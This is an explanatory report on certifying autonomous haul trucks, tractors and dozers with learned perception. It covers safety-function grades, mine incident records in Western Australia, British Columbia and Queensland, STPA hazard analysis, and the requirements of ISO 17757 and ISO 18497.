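# Certifying autonomous mining, farm and construction machines that use machine learning

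## What is being certified and what certification means

Autonomous mining, farm and construction machines are haul trucks, tractors, dozers, excavators and similar vehicles that work with nobody on board. The Japanese equipment maker Komatsu (2026) says it launched the first commercial system for mines in 2008. Many newer machines contain a *learned component*, a part of the software, such as a person detector or motion planner, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers wrote the safety standards for machinery for software whose behaviour can be fully specified before it is built. Anyone who certifies a machine with a learned component, or judges a certificate someone else signed, must work out how far those standards still apply.

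### From sensor to brake

All of these machines work in the same sequence. Sensors take measurements, perception software turns them into a description of the surroundings, planning software chooses a movement, control software converts the movement into commands, and the steering, drive and brakes carry out the commands. Perception and planning software can use machine learning, and in principle control software can too. The brakes, including their valves and wiring, are ordinary hardware.

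The first example is a Komatsu 930E, a haul truck with a payload of about 290 tonnes, in a closed mine. Komatsu's *Autonomous haulage system* lists its main parts. A satellite receiver determines the truck's position, and an onboard controller holds a detailed map of the haul roads, loading areas, dumps and refuelling bays. A central computer assigns the route. At the loading area, the shovel operator marks on a touch screen where the truck should stop, and releases it once it is full. An obstacle detection system uses radar and laser ranging to monitor the area around the truck, which slows or stops when the system detects a light vehicle or another machine.

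None of this needs a trained model. A laser scanner returns distances, and a programmer can write a rule that applies the brakes when any solid return is inside the lane and closer than the stopping distance. Caterpillar's competing system has much the same components. The parts list in Hawthorne Cat's *Cat Command for Hauling* includes satellite receivers accurate to under a metre with base-station corrections, radars, a 64-laser scanner, and a radio transmitter and receiver for stopping trucks remotely.

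The second machine is a driverless John Deere tractor that pulls a tillage tool across an open field. The farmer drives it to a field mapped beforehand, sets the job, adjusts the tool and leaves (AgriNews, *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers*, 2025). The tractor steers along the planned path with conventional satellite guidance, which Deere has sold for two decades. It differs from the truck in how it detects obstacles. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022) describes the first version, in which six pairs of stereo cameras photograph the surroundings three times a second. A neural network with about 10 million parameters takes four numbers for each pixel (red, green, blue and an estimated depth) and assigns the pixel to one of five classes: ground, sky, trees, large objects, or the tractor's own implement. The tractor stops if it detects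 an unknown object within about 10 metres.

Several people then look at the images independently. If they all agree that nothing was there, they restart the machine, in about 23 seconds altogether. If something was there, the farmer gets a message and decides what to do. The reviewers keep needless stops short, but they can't protect a person the tractor fails to detect, because the tractor doesn't stop in that case and they receive images only after a stop.

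Deere's second version has more cameras. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025) reports that its perception range has risen from 16 to 24 metres and its working speed by 40%. John Deere says the system takes about 100 milliseconds to judge whether the ground is safe to drive over. At the older camera rate, a tractor moving at 10 km/h covers roughly 0.9 metres between frames, so a person at the edge of a 10-metre zone would appear in about ten frames before the tractor arrived. Those frames are nearly identical, so a network that misses the person in the first may well miss them in the rest. The useful unit for safety is therefore the *encounter*, one complete approach of the machine to a person or obstacle. A count of correctly classified frames can make the system look far safer than a count of encounters that ended well.

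The two machines also differ in how much control their owners have over the site. A mine operator sets the traffic rules, maps the repetitive routes, restricts access and trains everyone who enters. For this reason, *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines* (Nordqvist, 2026) calls mines easier than public roads. A field has a mapped boundary, but a neighbour or a child can walk across it without any training. The bounded area in which a machine may run without an operator on board is its *autonomous operating zone*. The broader term *operating conditions* means the places, weather, speeds, surfaces and traffic that the approval covers.

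### Autonomous does not imply learned

Many established haulage systems rely mainly on positioning, maps, assigned routes and ranging sensors, so a certifier cannot assume that a driverless machine uses a neural network. A machine with conventional sensors may still use one, however. In Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022), a company consultant recalls that the trucks used to stop for dust nearly 200 times a day and says that, because of machine learning, they no longer even slow down for it. The scanner is still a laser, but trained software now separates dust from solid objects. If that software discarded the returns from a person standing in a dust cloud, the truck would not brake unless a second detection path bypassed the filter. A certifier would first want to know whether such a path exists, but the article, written for customers, gives no detail on this.

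The newer systems rely more on machine learning. International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025) reports that many recent entrants focus on AI-based systems and that Komatsu and Caterpillar are moving the same way. It also reports that suppliers are starting to mix driverless and manned machines, which they once kept apart in ring-fenced zones. In autonomous construction machines, machine learning is prominent from the start. Equipment World's *Caterpillar Previews 5 Autonomous Equipment Lines at CES* covers a driverless dozer, excavator, wheel loader, compactor and haul truck. Caterpillar says all five rely on machine learning and computer vision, along with laser, radar and satellite sensors.

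The fleets have grown quickly. GlobalData counted 5,684 autonomous haul trucks at surface mines in July 2026, 3,843 of them in China (*Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026*, 2026). The total includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which have the equipment but may still carry drivers. The firm's counts for China, as reported by Mining Technology, were 2,090 a year earlier and 562 the year before that. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) gives a worldwide total of 1,070 for 2022, when two-thirds of the trucks worked in Australia.

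Suppliers' own figures are fairly consistent with this. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large autonomous truck in April 2026, and Caterpillar's *Building on a 40-Year Legacy of Development Expertise* (2026) put its fleet at more than 820 in January. Together, these figures are close to the 1,841 trucks GlobalData counts outside China. Inside China, EACON had over 2,000 trucks running by November 2025, according to International Mining, and CiDi had more than 1,700 vehicles by July 2026, according to Nordqvist. The often-repeated claim that a tenth of China's mining trucks are now driverless comes from CiDi's chief executive, according to Mining Digital's *CiDi Eyes Overseas Expansion for Autonomous Mining*. At Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia, the share is about 90%.

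Farms are far behind. *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress* (Reichenberger, 2025) quotes Deere's chief technology officer as saying in November 2025 that the number of farms using its driverless tillage "would round up to 100". The announcement *Autonomous Fleet of Tractors Works 255,000 Acres of Sugarcane Fields 24/7* (2026) calls a deployment of five tractors at the grower U.S. Sugar the largest commercial one in the United States.

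None of these counts gives the share of machines that use learned perception. GlobalData sorts trucks by make, payload, fuel, commodity and region, and it is not obvious whether a Caterpillar truck with a conventional laser and a trained dust filter should count as using learned perception. The growth of the newer Chinese fleets suggests that the share is rising, but this is an inference from suppliers' product descriptions, not a measurement.

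### Safety functions and their grades

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control systems doing their job correctly. One example is a circuit that cuts the drive when someone opens a gate. A fence around a pit also contributes to safety, but it does not rely on a control system. The unit of analysis is the *safety function*, a function that must work to keep risk acceptable, such as stopping when a person is in the path. It brings the machine to a *safe state*, which usually means stopped and unable to restart by itself.

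Engineers grade safety functions by how dependable they must be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels* (SIL), with 4 the most demanding. ISO 13849, a standard for machinery controls, has five *performance levels* (PL), from a to e. Each grade limits the rate of dangerous failures and sets rules for design and development, which are stricter at higher grades. The grade applies to the whole function, from sensor to brake. If the software between a truck's laser scanner and its brake valve does not meet SIL 2, the stopping function does not meet it either, even if the scanner is sold as suitable for SIL 2.

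The word "dangerous" excludes safe failures, such as a tractor halting for no reason, which its owner will complain about. A dangerous failure, such as a tractor driving on towards a person, may leave no record if the person steps aside in time.

The grades rest on a distinction between two kinds of fault. Hardware wears out at random, and engineers have long used failure statistics to predict it. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, design or code, and it will fail again whenever the same circumstances return. For software faults, the standards rely chiefly on written requirements, reviews, restricted programming practices, analysis, and tests that trace back to each requirement. *Deterministic assurance* is the confidence gained this way, by showing that a design meets a complete specification. *Statistical validation* is confidence gained by measuring how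 often a system fails in a sample of tests or operating hours. Caterpillar's statement that its trucks have hauled over 11 billion tonnes with no reported injuries is statistical evidence, but tonnes are a poor unit for it because they don't measure how often anyone stood in a truck's way.

*Verification* checks whether the result of a development step meets the requirements for that step, and *validation* checks whether the finished system does what its users need where they will use it. For example, an engineer verifies that a stop command reaches the tractor's brakes within the time the design allows. To validate the stopping function, the team has to test the tractor in a real field, at dusk and in dust, to find out whether it stops for someone crouching in the stubble.

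### The specification that a trained detector lacks

Verification requires a stated requirement to check against. This is easy to write for a simple laser detector, which must detect a target of a stated size and reflectivity, at a stated distance, within a stated time. A technician can set up the target and check. The requirement is complete because it refers only to physical quantities, but a truck that relies on such a simple detector stops for dust 200 times a day.

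For the tractor's network, the requirement would have to define what a person looks like to a camera in every posture and light, including when half hidden by machinery or crops. Nobody can write that definition, which is why engineers train a network instead. Deere's engineers supplied more than 200 million image pairs from close to 20 American states as examples. Reviewers can still verify that the code multiplies its numbers correctly and delivers an answer on time, but they cannot trace any of the 10 million parameters to a requirement about people. If the parameters are badly chosen, the network will give wrong answers even when the code runs correctly.

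One reply is that the specification need not list every object and could instead require the machine to stop for anything other than drivable ground. Deere's design comes close to this, but the difficulty is then deciding what counts as "ground". Miller (2023), in *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech*, reports that early tractors kept stopping for birds, which the image collection had not fully covered. Later, insects caused stops too. According to the head of the Deere subsidiary that built the system, a single moth could halt a 40,000-pound machine at night when its lights were on. Customers also discovered that wind direction was an operating condition. Blowing debris still causes stops, and farmers have responded by redrawing their field boundaries so that the tractor works straight into the wind or straight away from it.

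All of these surprises were safe failures, and people noticed them because a stopped tractor is hard to overlook. They show that the examples left gaps, but not how many gaps cause the opposite error, where the network labels a person as ground.

Designers can make safety depend less on the network by adding a *protective layer*, which is conventional, separately assured equipment that can limit or stop the machine whatever the learned component outputs. Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* describes a kit that combines a neural network with radar-based safety sensors and physical bumper bars. A bumper bar's specification is very short because the bar only has to cut the drive when pressed. It also works only on contact, so it is less useful the faster the tractor is moving.

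### Four things that people call certification

People in this industry use "certified" loosely. Mining Digital reports that, according to CiDi, China's National Institute of Metrology certified CiDi's trucks in 2022 as 104% as efficient as human-driven ones. That certificate covers productivity, not whether a truck will stop for a person. Even when discussing safety, people use the word for four different acts.

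A manufacturer may declare that its own machine meets the applicable rules. In the European Union, the makers of most machinery do this by signing a declaration of conformity. The signature makes the company legally accountable, but it does not mean that anyone outside the company examined the machine.

An independent assessment body may examine a product against a named standard and issue a certificate. The product is often a component, such as a safety controller or a laser scanner, and the certificate applies to one version used within the limits in its manual. A driverless truck can contain several certified parts even if nobody has assessed the function that joins them or the trained model it uses.

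A regulator's permission is a public authority's decision that a machine may operate, generally at a given place and under conditions. Practice varies widely between countries and industries. In some places the authority publishes guidance and leaves the duty of safe operation with the company; Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a 2015 code of practice from Western Australia and a 2020 guideline from New South Wales.

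The last step is the mine's own acceptance. Before the trucks start work, the site's managers check that the system suits their ramps, radio coverage and mix of manned vehicles. Of the four parties, only they see the machine where it will run. Farms seldom have an equivalent step. The farmer who maps the field and starts the machine has no safety department and no means of testing a neural network, so nearly all of the judgement is left to the manufacturer.

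Any of these parties may ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe under stated operating conditions. For the 930E, the argument can rely on access control, mapped roads and a detector with a physical specification. For the tractor, much of the argument has to rely on the network's test results and on any conventional equipment that protects people in the field when the network makes a mistake.

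## Finding the hazards in incident records

A safety case starts from a list of hazards, the situations in which the machine could hurt somebody. An assessor can write much of that list without incident records, but several mine regulators publish short accounts of what has gone wrong, which can also be used. The assessor turns an account into a hazard by dropping the local detail and keeping what the machine did and what, if anything, protected people. In February 2016, for example, a truck in Western Australia braked on a freshly watered road and slid to rest about 4 metres outside its lane. The assessor would list this as "truck leaves its lane on a slippery surface". No other vehicle was nearby, but the assessor has to treat that as luck and can't count it as protection.

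Burgess-Limerick and colleagues read 53 such summaries of haul-truck incidents in Western Australia, dating from January 2010 to May 2021. In 18, a manned vehicle entered the stretch of road assigned to an autonomous truck, which then braked, and seven of these ended in a collision. In ten, a truck lost traction on a wet road. The rest varied. In June 2014, a driver calibrating a truck accidentally switched it into manual mode, and 15 seconds later it mounted the windrow, the bank of loose earth along the road. Some cases had nothing to do with autonomy. In one, lightning struck a truck and burst a tyre, which could have been much worse with a driver in the cab.

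### Manned vehicles in the truck's path

WorkSafe Western Australia's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* describes one of the collisions, which happened on a night shift in August 2014. The control room operator directed an autonomous truck to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and the loop existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted or marked them on the ground. A water cart, which wets the roads to keep dust down, was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck's path but did not realise the truck was about to turn, and took evasive action too late. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The cart driver received minor injuries.

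The truck's detector found the cart, so a better detector might have gained a little time but would not have removed the cause. The hazard is that the road in the control system differs from the road that people can see. WorkSafe Western Australia blamed the mine's procedures for planning and assigning roads, which no certificate for the truck would cover.

Wrong or missing entries in the control system have similar effects. In May 2018 an autonomous drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because somebody had entered the boundary incorrectly. Workers saw the rig and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from a manned drill. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues note that trucks at another site drove into closed areas when light-vehicle crews forgot to lock those areas electronically.

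The screens in manned vehicles are supposed to prevent such encounters, but they have contributed to several. In December 2014 the driver of a light vehicle was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats when he crossed a truck's lane, and the two vehicles stopped about 4 metres apart. A month later another driver was zooming out on the screen to find a truck's path when he saw its headlights turn towards him. In June 2019 a light tower was shining into the windscreen of a water cart, so its driver relied on the screen, misread a truck's position and stopped 3 metres from it. Given these cases, an assessor should list the screen as a source of distraction and misreading as well as a measure that lowers the risk.

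A different kind of near miss happened in January 2018. A truck was turning at an intersection when a light vehicle came through from the opposite direction. The truck braked to a stop, and the light vehicle passed less than 10 metres away. Its driver neither stopped nor reported the incident. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver had come to trust the truck to brake, and they point out that the same behaviour on a slippery road could plausibly kill someone. This hazard may well get worse as detection improves, because people will have more reason to rely on trucks to stop.

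### Trucks that slide

Stopping is usually the safe state, but braking hard on a slippery ramp can take a truck out of its lane. In July 2017 an empty truck was descending a curved ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost their grip. The ramp had too much water on it. The truck braked moderately and slowed to 9 km/h, still in its lane. Then it crossed the edge of its programmed path, which triggered the strongest braking response, and it slid into the windrow. Engineers who analysed the truck's data found that it had operated as designed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues doubt that emergency braking is the best response to a slide.

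In March 2019, after heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, an empty driverless truck slid out of its lane and collided with a loaded one, also driverless. Mining Technology gives their speeds as 14 and 27 km/h. Nobody was nearby. The state's director of mine safety said that BHP had not limited the trucks' speed when the unexpected rain fell, and his department issued an improvement notice. The state's code of practice would not have helped much, because it mentioned suspending operations in adverse weather but had no specific guidance on heavy rain.

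A driver can feel a road becoming slippery and slow down, but a remote controller depends on people in the pit to report it and has plenty of other work. One controller told Todd Pascoe, who studied driverless-truck incidents for a doctorate, that each controller looks after about 25 trucks. The hazard list therefore needs an entry for "speed too high for the actual surface", with a note on who or what is supposed to report the surface condition.

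Slides also dominate a newer record from Canada. Mines in British Columbia must report incidents that caused, or could have caused, serious injury, illness or death, according to the B.C. government's *Mining incident reporting and information*. The government's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) describes each one in a sentence or two. The table counts the entries involving autonomous machines in eight weeks of 2025 and 2026.

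| Week of the B.C. report | All incidents | Autonomous | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–23 February 2025 | 19 | 4 | Four slides, one of them into a stopped autonomous truck |
| 11–17 August 2025 | 21 | 2 | One slide, one burst tyre |
| 15–21 September 2025 | 14 | 2 | One truck off course on a wet road, one tyre fire |
| 22–28 December 2025 | 20 | 6 | Five slides, one worker boarding without the required protection |
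| 29 December 2025–4 January 2026 | 15 | 3 | Three slides |
| 16–22 February 2026 | 19 | 3 | One slide, one unexplained lane departure, one contractor in the zone without the required controls |
| 23 February–1 March 2026 | 24 | 6 | Five slides, one unauthorised vehicle in the zone |
| 10–16 August 2026 | 18 | 3 | Two unexplained lane departures, one light vehicle in the zone without the required protections |

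Of the 29 autonomous entries, 20 involve lost traction (counting the truck that left its course on a wet road), and 18 of those are from the five winter weeks. Four of the 29 are breaches of the rules for entering the zone or boarding a truck. The only person who needed treatment was a water-truck operator, who received first aid for a headache and for ear and neck pain after a tyre burst nearby.

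These figures don't give a rate, and 29 in 150 probably overstates the usual share, because all eight weeks have at least one autonomous entry and most weeks of the two years are missing. Manned trucks slide as well. In the week ending 4 January 2026, the B.C. government listed three slides by autonomous trucks and five by haul trucks that it did not label as autonomous. Anyone repeating the count should search the descriptions as well as the category headings, because the February 2025 slides are listed under "out of control" and the "autonomous" heading appears only in later reports.

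The B.C. government reported that in January 2026 an autonomous truck slid down a ramp, hit the berm, spun round and struck another autonomous truck. In June 2026 it reported that two unauthorised vehicles had entered an autonomous zone without the required protections. It also recorded that an empty truck leaving a dump at 54 km/h in early 2025 made an emergency stop and left its lane. Designing trucks to stop suddenly for more reasons may reduce collisions with people but increase the number of slides.

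### Machines that start again after a stop

On 11 February 2019 an autonomous truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in Western Australia reversed into a parked one. According to a newspaper account quoted by Burgess-Limerick and colleagues, the truck was reversing when it lost its wireless connection and stopped. When the connection returned, its laser scanner detected the truck behind it and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed anyway. *Australian miner Fortescue says two driverless trucks involved in low-speed incident* (Burton, 2019) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that this was not the result of "any failure of the autonomous system". Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think there was some kind of communications failure. Whoever compiles the hazard list does not have to settle this, because either way a truck that had stopped for an obstacle moved towards it, and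 the obstacle could have been an occupied vehicle.

In December of the same year, people were much closer. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety, describes how two trucks drove off as workers were boarding them:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Two autonomous trucks stopped, and the mine sent two operators to recover them manually.
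2. People on site believed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not resume by themselves. In fact the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the system was keeping the trucks out of a "safety bubble" it projected around those vehicles.
3. Acting on the mistaken belief, staff deactivated the nearby vehicles in turn. When they deactivated the last one, the bubble disappeared.
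4. The trucks returned to their last command, sounded their horns twice and moved forward. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other stepped out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks had been in "exception mode", in which they are stationary while they wait for a condition to clear but can restart by themselves. A truck is safe to approach only when it is "suspended", so the definition of a safe state must require more than being stationary. Lights on the outside show the mode, but the operators did not notice them. DMIRS also lists the trucks' failure to detect a person about to board as a cause, but does not say whether any sensor covered that spot.

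A similar incident happened in Queensland in August 2023. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate's *Incident periodical* (2023) reports that after the trucks serving an excavator lost communications, the excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The operator was on the way back when communications returned, and a truck that had already lined up for loading began to reverse. The operator could not move the boom clear in time, and the collision damaged a hydraulic cylinder.

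*Implications of an autonomous truck incident*, in Australia's Mining Monthly, identifies the mine as Goonyella and the truck as a Caterpillar. It quotes the chief inspector of coal mines saying that the equipment had no defects. A union safety representative said that no vehicle should operate while a worker is on the ground in the area. The inspectorate phrased its recommendations as questions for mines: whether an alarm sounds before trucks start up, whether operators must first confirm by radio, and whether excavators should be able to recognise an empty seat. Each of these measures could become a safety function that an assessor can grade.

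Australia's Mining Monthly knew of no earlier collision between an autonomous truck and an excavator in Australia. At least one such collision has since been reported elsewhere. *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* says that a union at BHP's Chilean copper mine reported a truck hitting a shovel on 25 August 2025 and another truck overturning the week before. BHP replied that one of the incidents had happened in March. Because the union and BHP disagree on the date, an assessor can take the type of event from the report but should not rely on its details.

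### The dozer at Wilpinjong

The most detailed investigation involves a dozer, a machine also common on construction sites. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) covers an accident in May 2019 at Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales. Three Caterpillar dozers were pushing rock along parallel slots while a trainee, with an instructor, supervised them from a trailer. Each dozer could make up to 12 passes before it needed attention. A manned 120-tonne excavator was working behind them, at the foot of a rock face.

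The mine had several protections, but none worked for this excavator. Two electronic boundaries surrounded the area. The outer one raised an alarm if a suitably equipped vehicle crossed it, and the inner one stopped any dozer that tried to leave. The excavator had been inside both all shift, so it crossed neither. It did not have the dozers' positioning system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its other position unit, so its location did not appear on the supervisor's screen or reach the dozers. A windrow should have separated the excavator from the dozers, but there was none behind slot 16. After lunch the crews discussed the afternoon's work without reviewing each dozer's location, and the excavator operator thought all three had moved south.

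One dozer was still in slot 16. It reversed into the excavator while the trainee was looking into a fault on another dozer. It pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres into the rock face, then hit it several more times as it kept reversing, because the dozer had not yet reached its programmed coordinates. It stopped 14 seconds after the first contact, when its software detected that the tracks were slipping. The operator was unhurt.

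The mine had identified collision avoidance as a possible control in its risk assessment but judged it not reasonably practicable. After the accident, it installed a system that stops any dozer within 20 metres of the excavator. The regulator notes that companies often assume their controls are adequate because they know of no previous incident. An assessor who lists hazards only from past incidents makes the same assumption.

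### Hazards in which no part failed

Conventional hazard analysis mostly works by listing a machine's parts, supposing that each one fails, and following the consequences. This would have missed a collision in October 2018, in which every part worked as its designers intended. An autonomous truck had stopped on a ramp, and other trucks were passing it in a single lane. A worker got in, started it and drove up the ramp into the path of a passing truck. His truck's position system took some time to begin broadcasting after the restart, and the driver had no warning of this. He also could not see the truck coming up behind.

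Burgess-Limerick and colleagues use this case and the boarding incident to argue that mines also need methods such as *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). One part, the communications trailer, did fail in the boarding incident. A conventional analysis could have included that failure, but it would probably have listed the consequence as "trucks stop", which looks like the desired result.

STPA, which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as a problem of control. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of the control room, the fleet software, the truck's controller and the workers in the pit, showing who or what controls what and which commands and information pass between them. For every command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous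 to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to end it too early or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out how each dangerous case could happen, including through people and software acting correctly on wrong information.

The command "move" shows how this works:

| How the command becomes dangerous | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A truck stays on a ramp and others have to squeeze past it (October 2018) |
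| Given when it is unsafe | Trucks drive off as workers board them (December 2019) |
| Given at the wrong time | A truck reverses before the excavator operator is back at the controls (Goonyella, 2023) |
| Continued too long | A dozer keeps reversing after it has hit an excavator (Wilpinjong, 2019) |

For the boarding case, the analyst would ask why the software might issue "move" while somebody is on the ladder. It could do so because the condition that held the trucks covered vehicles but not workers on foot. The analyst would also ask why a worker might climb up at that moment, and would find that only the mode lights distinguish a waiting truck from one that is safe to board. Both answers come from the design, so an analyst could have found them before any truck moved. They lead to a requirement that a truck not leave a stop until somebody who can account for everyone near it has released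 it.

For a learned component, STPA can produce the entry "detector reports a clear path when a person is there" and show which commands depend on that report. It does not estimate how often this error or any other event will happen, and it relies on the analyst to draw a complete diagram.

### The fall in incidents at Jimblebar

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues conclude that autonomous haulage has a markedly lower collision risk than manned haulage. Their main example is the Jimblebar mine, where the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the mine introduced driverless trucks. The figure comes from a 2022 article in which Pascoe and his two thesis supervisors analysed the mine's own incident records. Pascoe describes his 2020 thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site*, as the first evaluation of its kind. It compares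 the causes of incidents with the experiences of people who worked around the trucks.

The comparison is between earlier and later years at one mine and counts manned and driverless trucks together, so it is hard to say what caused the fall. Driverless haulage normally comes with restricted access, extra training and position screens in the manned vehicles, and some of these would also reduce collisions between trucks with drivers. A certifier therefore can't use the 90% figure to decide how much credit to give the truck's obstacle detection. Reporting may also have changed. An autonomous truck logs small slides that a driver might not report, so the true improvement could be even larger. It could also be smaller, because a pit with fewer drivers has fewer witnesses to report near misses.

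Rio Tinto has reported a tenfold difference in near-collisions between its autonomous and manned sites. The comparison is the company's own, and the mines may differ in layout and traffic, but it does not depend on one mine's before-and-after record. A large effect is also to be expected because drivers can fall asleep at the wheel. In the first eight months of 2023, the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate received 25 reports of collisions or unplanned movements of heavy vehicles that mentioned a microsleep, and 80% of the workers involved were driving dump trucks. The fall at Jimblebar is therefore probably real and mostly due to the changeover, though the same percentage should not be expected at another mine.

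RSHQ's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026), an alert from Queensland's mine safety regulator, reports that a passenger in a light vehicle died in a collision with a haul truck at Peak Downs on 24 July 2026. The haul truck had a driver, who was uninjured, so this death belongs on the manned side of the comparison.

### What the records leave out

The Western Australian summaries do not include the hours the trucks worked, so nobody can turn the 53 cases into a failure rate. Companies publish totals in kilometres or tonnes rather than encounters. Fortescue said in 2019 that its trucks had travelled more than 24.7 million kilometres since 2012, and Komatsu's trucks had moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes by April 2026, according to CIM Magazine's *Weekly mining news recap*.

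The records also favour cases in which detection worked. The mine learned details of the January 2018 near miss from replays, after the truck had braked for the light vehicle. If the truck had not detected the vehicle and the two had passed 10 metres apart, no braking would have drawn attention to the event. British Columbia's reporting duty has the same weakness, since a mine can only report a danger that somebody noticed. A certifier of a learned detector most needs to know when it fails to detect a person, but if that person walks away unharmed and nobody notices, the mine has nothing to report.

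Readers also cannot tell from the summaries whether a learned component was involved. In October 2018 an autonomous drill rig hit a parked light vehicle, and the mine took its other autonomous rigs out of service while it tested their hazard detection. The published summary does not explain why the detection failed. Dust may have blocked a sensor, or a trained model may have classified the vehicle as ground. The three lane departures in British Columbia are also unexplained. The records are good evidence that a hazard exists, but they cannot show whether machine learning makes it more or less likely.

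All of these series cover mines, not farms or building sites, so an assessor of a tractor has to check whether each hazard could arise in the same way on a farm. The restart hazard could, because a farmhand could walk up to clear straw from the tillage tool in the 23 seconds or so that Deere's remote reviewers need to restart a stopped tractor. The assessor should find out whether the reviewers see live images or only those from the moment of the stop, and whether any camera covers the place where the farmhand would stand.

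## Applying ISO 17757 and ISO 18497

After listing the hazards, an assessor needs to know which of them existing standards address. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) deal specifically with driverless off-road machines: ISO 17757 for earth-moving and mining machines, and the four-part ISO 18497 for farm machines. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it.

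ISO divides machinery safety standards into three types. Type A gives basic principles for all machinery, type B covers one aspect of safety across many machines, and type C sets detailed requirements for one group of machines and overrides the other two where they conflict. ISO 17757 is type C. All four parts of ISO 18497 are type B, and ISO wrote them partly to guide type C standards that do not exist yet. An assessor can therefore check a truck against the requirements in ISO 17757, but for a tractor will mostly find principles in ISO 18497 and have to derive the requirements from the manufacturer's risk assessment.

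### ISO 17757 covers the whole site

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) is the current edition of ISO 17757. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous machines at surface and underground sites, and to the systems and infrastructure that support them. The assessor therefore has to examine the radio network and the control room as well as the truck. The standard does not cover ordinary remote control. It also excludes single automated features, such as automatic digging, unless they are part of an autonomous system.

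The second edition closely follows the first, from 2017. Takeda (2019), a Komatsu engineer who reported on a July 2018 meeting of the responsible working group, describes the changes as minor ones to electromagnetic compatibility, brakes and steering. The 2019 contents list keeps the earlier clauses in order and adds one on conformity assessment, with a checking form as an annex. The 2017 wording is therefore a fair guide to most of the current requirements, but an assessor should check the current text before citing a requirement, especially on brakes and steering.

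The first edition of ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017) starts with a documented risk assessment that follows ISO 12100, the general standard on the subject. The manufacturer or system integrator must reduce every identified risk to an acceptable level. The safety-related parts of the control system must reach "the appropriate functional safety performance level", for which ISO names IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and two other standards as examples. The level a person detector needs depends on the risk assessment, and ISO does not specify it.

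### Stopping, and starting again

A control room must have an *all-stop*, which halts every machine under its operator's control. If the risk assessment shows a need, the site must also have a separate *remote stop*, a mobile device that halts every machine within a set range. After either kind of stop, no machine may move again until an operator intervenes.

That restart rule applies after an all-stop, which the trucks in the boarding incident of December 2019 had not received. The clause on stop systems does not extend the rule to a truck that has paused for an obstacle or a lost connection. The definition of a safe state does not rule out an unexpected restart either. ISO defines a safe state as any condition, whether the machine is operating or shut down, in which the risk assessment finds the risk acceptable. A truck that is waiting and free to restart can therefore be in a safe state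 if the mine's assessment finds that risk acceptable.

ISO provides for an *approach mode*, in which the machine will not move unless someone on board intervenes, and requires an indication that the machine is in this mode. It also recommends a flashing blue light for autonomous mode and a flashing green one for manual. Since the workers in the boarding incident did not notice the mode lights, an assessor should probably treat such lights as weak protection and ask who puts a truck into approach mode before anybody walks up to it.

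The braking requirement also leaves out the time that an autonomous machine takes to detect a person and decide to brake. Testers measure braking on a manned machine from the moment the driver presses the pedal, but under the 2017 wording they measure it on an autonomous machine from the moment the brake subsystem receives its command. At 40 km/h, the speed of the truck that hit the water cart in 2014, a truck covers about 11 metres per second, so a detector that is two seconds slower than planned adds about 22 metres to the stopping distance that the brake test does not measure. ISO recommends that suppliers of stop systems document the expected and maximum delay before the brakes act, but sets no limit on either.

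ISO's requirements are closer to the problems in the incident records when it comes to slippery roads. The controls must be able to brake the machine safely within the specified operating environment, and ISO gives braking under adverse conditions as an example. The system must also adapt to changes in the environment, within stated constraints, but people may do this instead, for instance by lowering speeds or closing an area. A mine that assigns this job to its remote controllers should have to explain how they will find out that a particular ramp is wet.

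The requirements on power and steering are the easiest to assess, because a technician can disconnect a cable and see how the machine responds. The machine must maintain a safe state if it unexpectedly loses electrical power or if a single fault occurs in the electronic steering controller. Its batteries must also hold enough charge for an orderly shutdown.

### Positioning, maps, perception and planning

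ISO lists the positioning technologies a machine might use, from satellite receivers to laser scanners and cameras, and five ways they can fail. The machine may have the wrong absolute position, the wrong position relative to a local reference, the wrong orientation, a position that does not line up with the terrain map, or no position at all. The accuracy a machine needs depends on its speed and location, so accuracy that is adequate on a wide haul road may be inadequate at the edge of a dump.

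The *digital terrain map*, a digital topographical description of the site, has its own clause. Two annexes are relevant to mismatches between the map and the ground, such as the one behind the water-cart collision. One covers fitting the autonomous system into site planning, and the other covers managing changes. Both are *informative*, which in ISO's usage means that they give guidance but impose no requirements.

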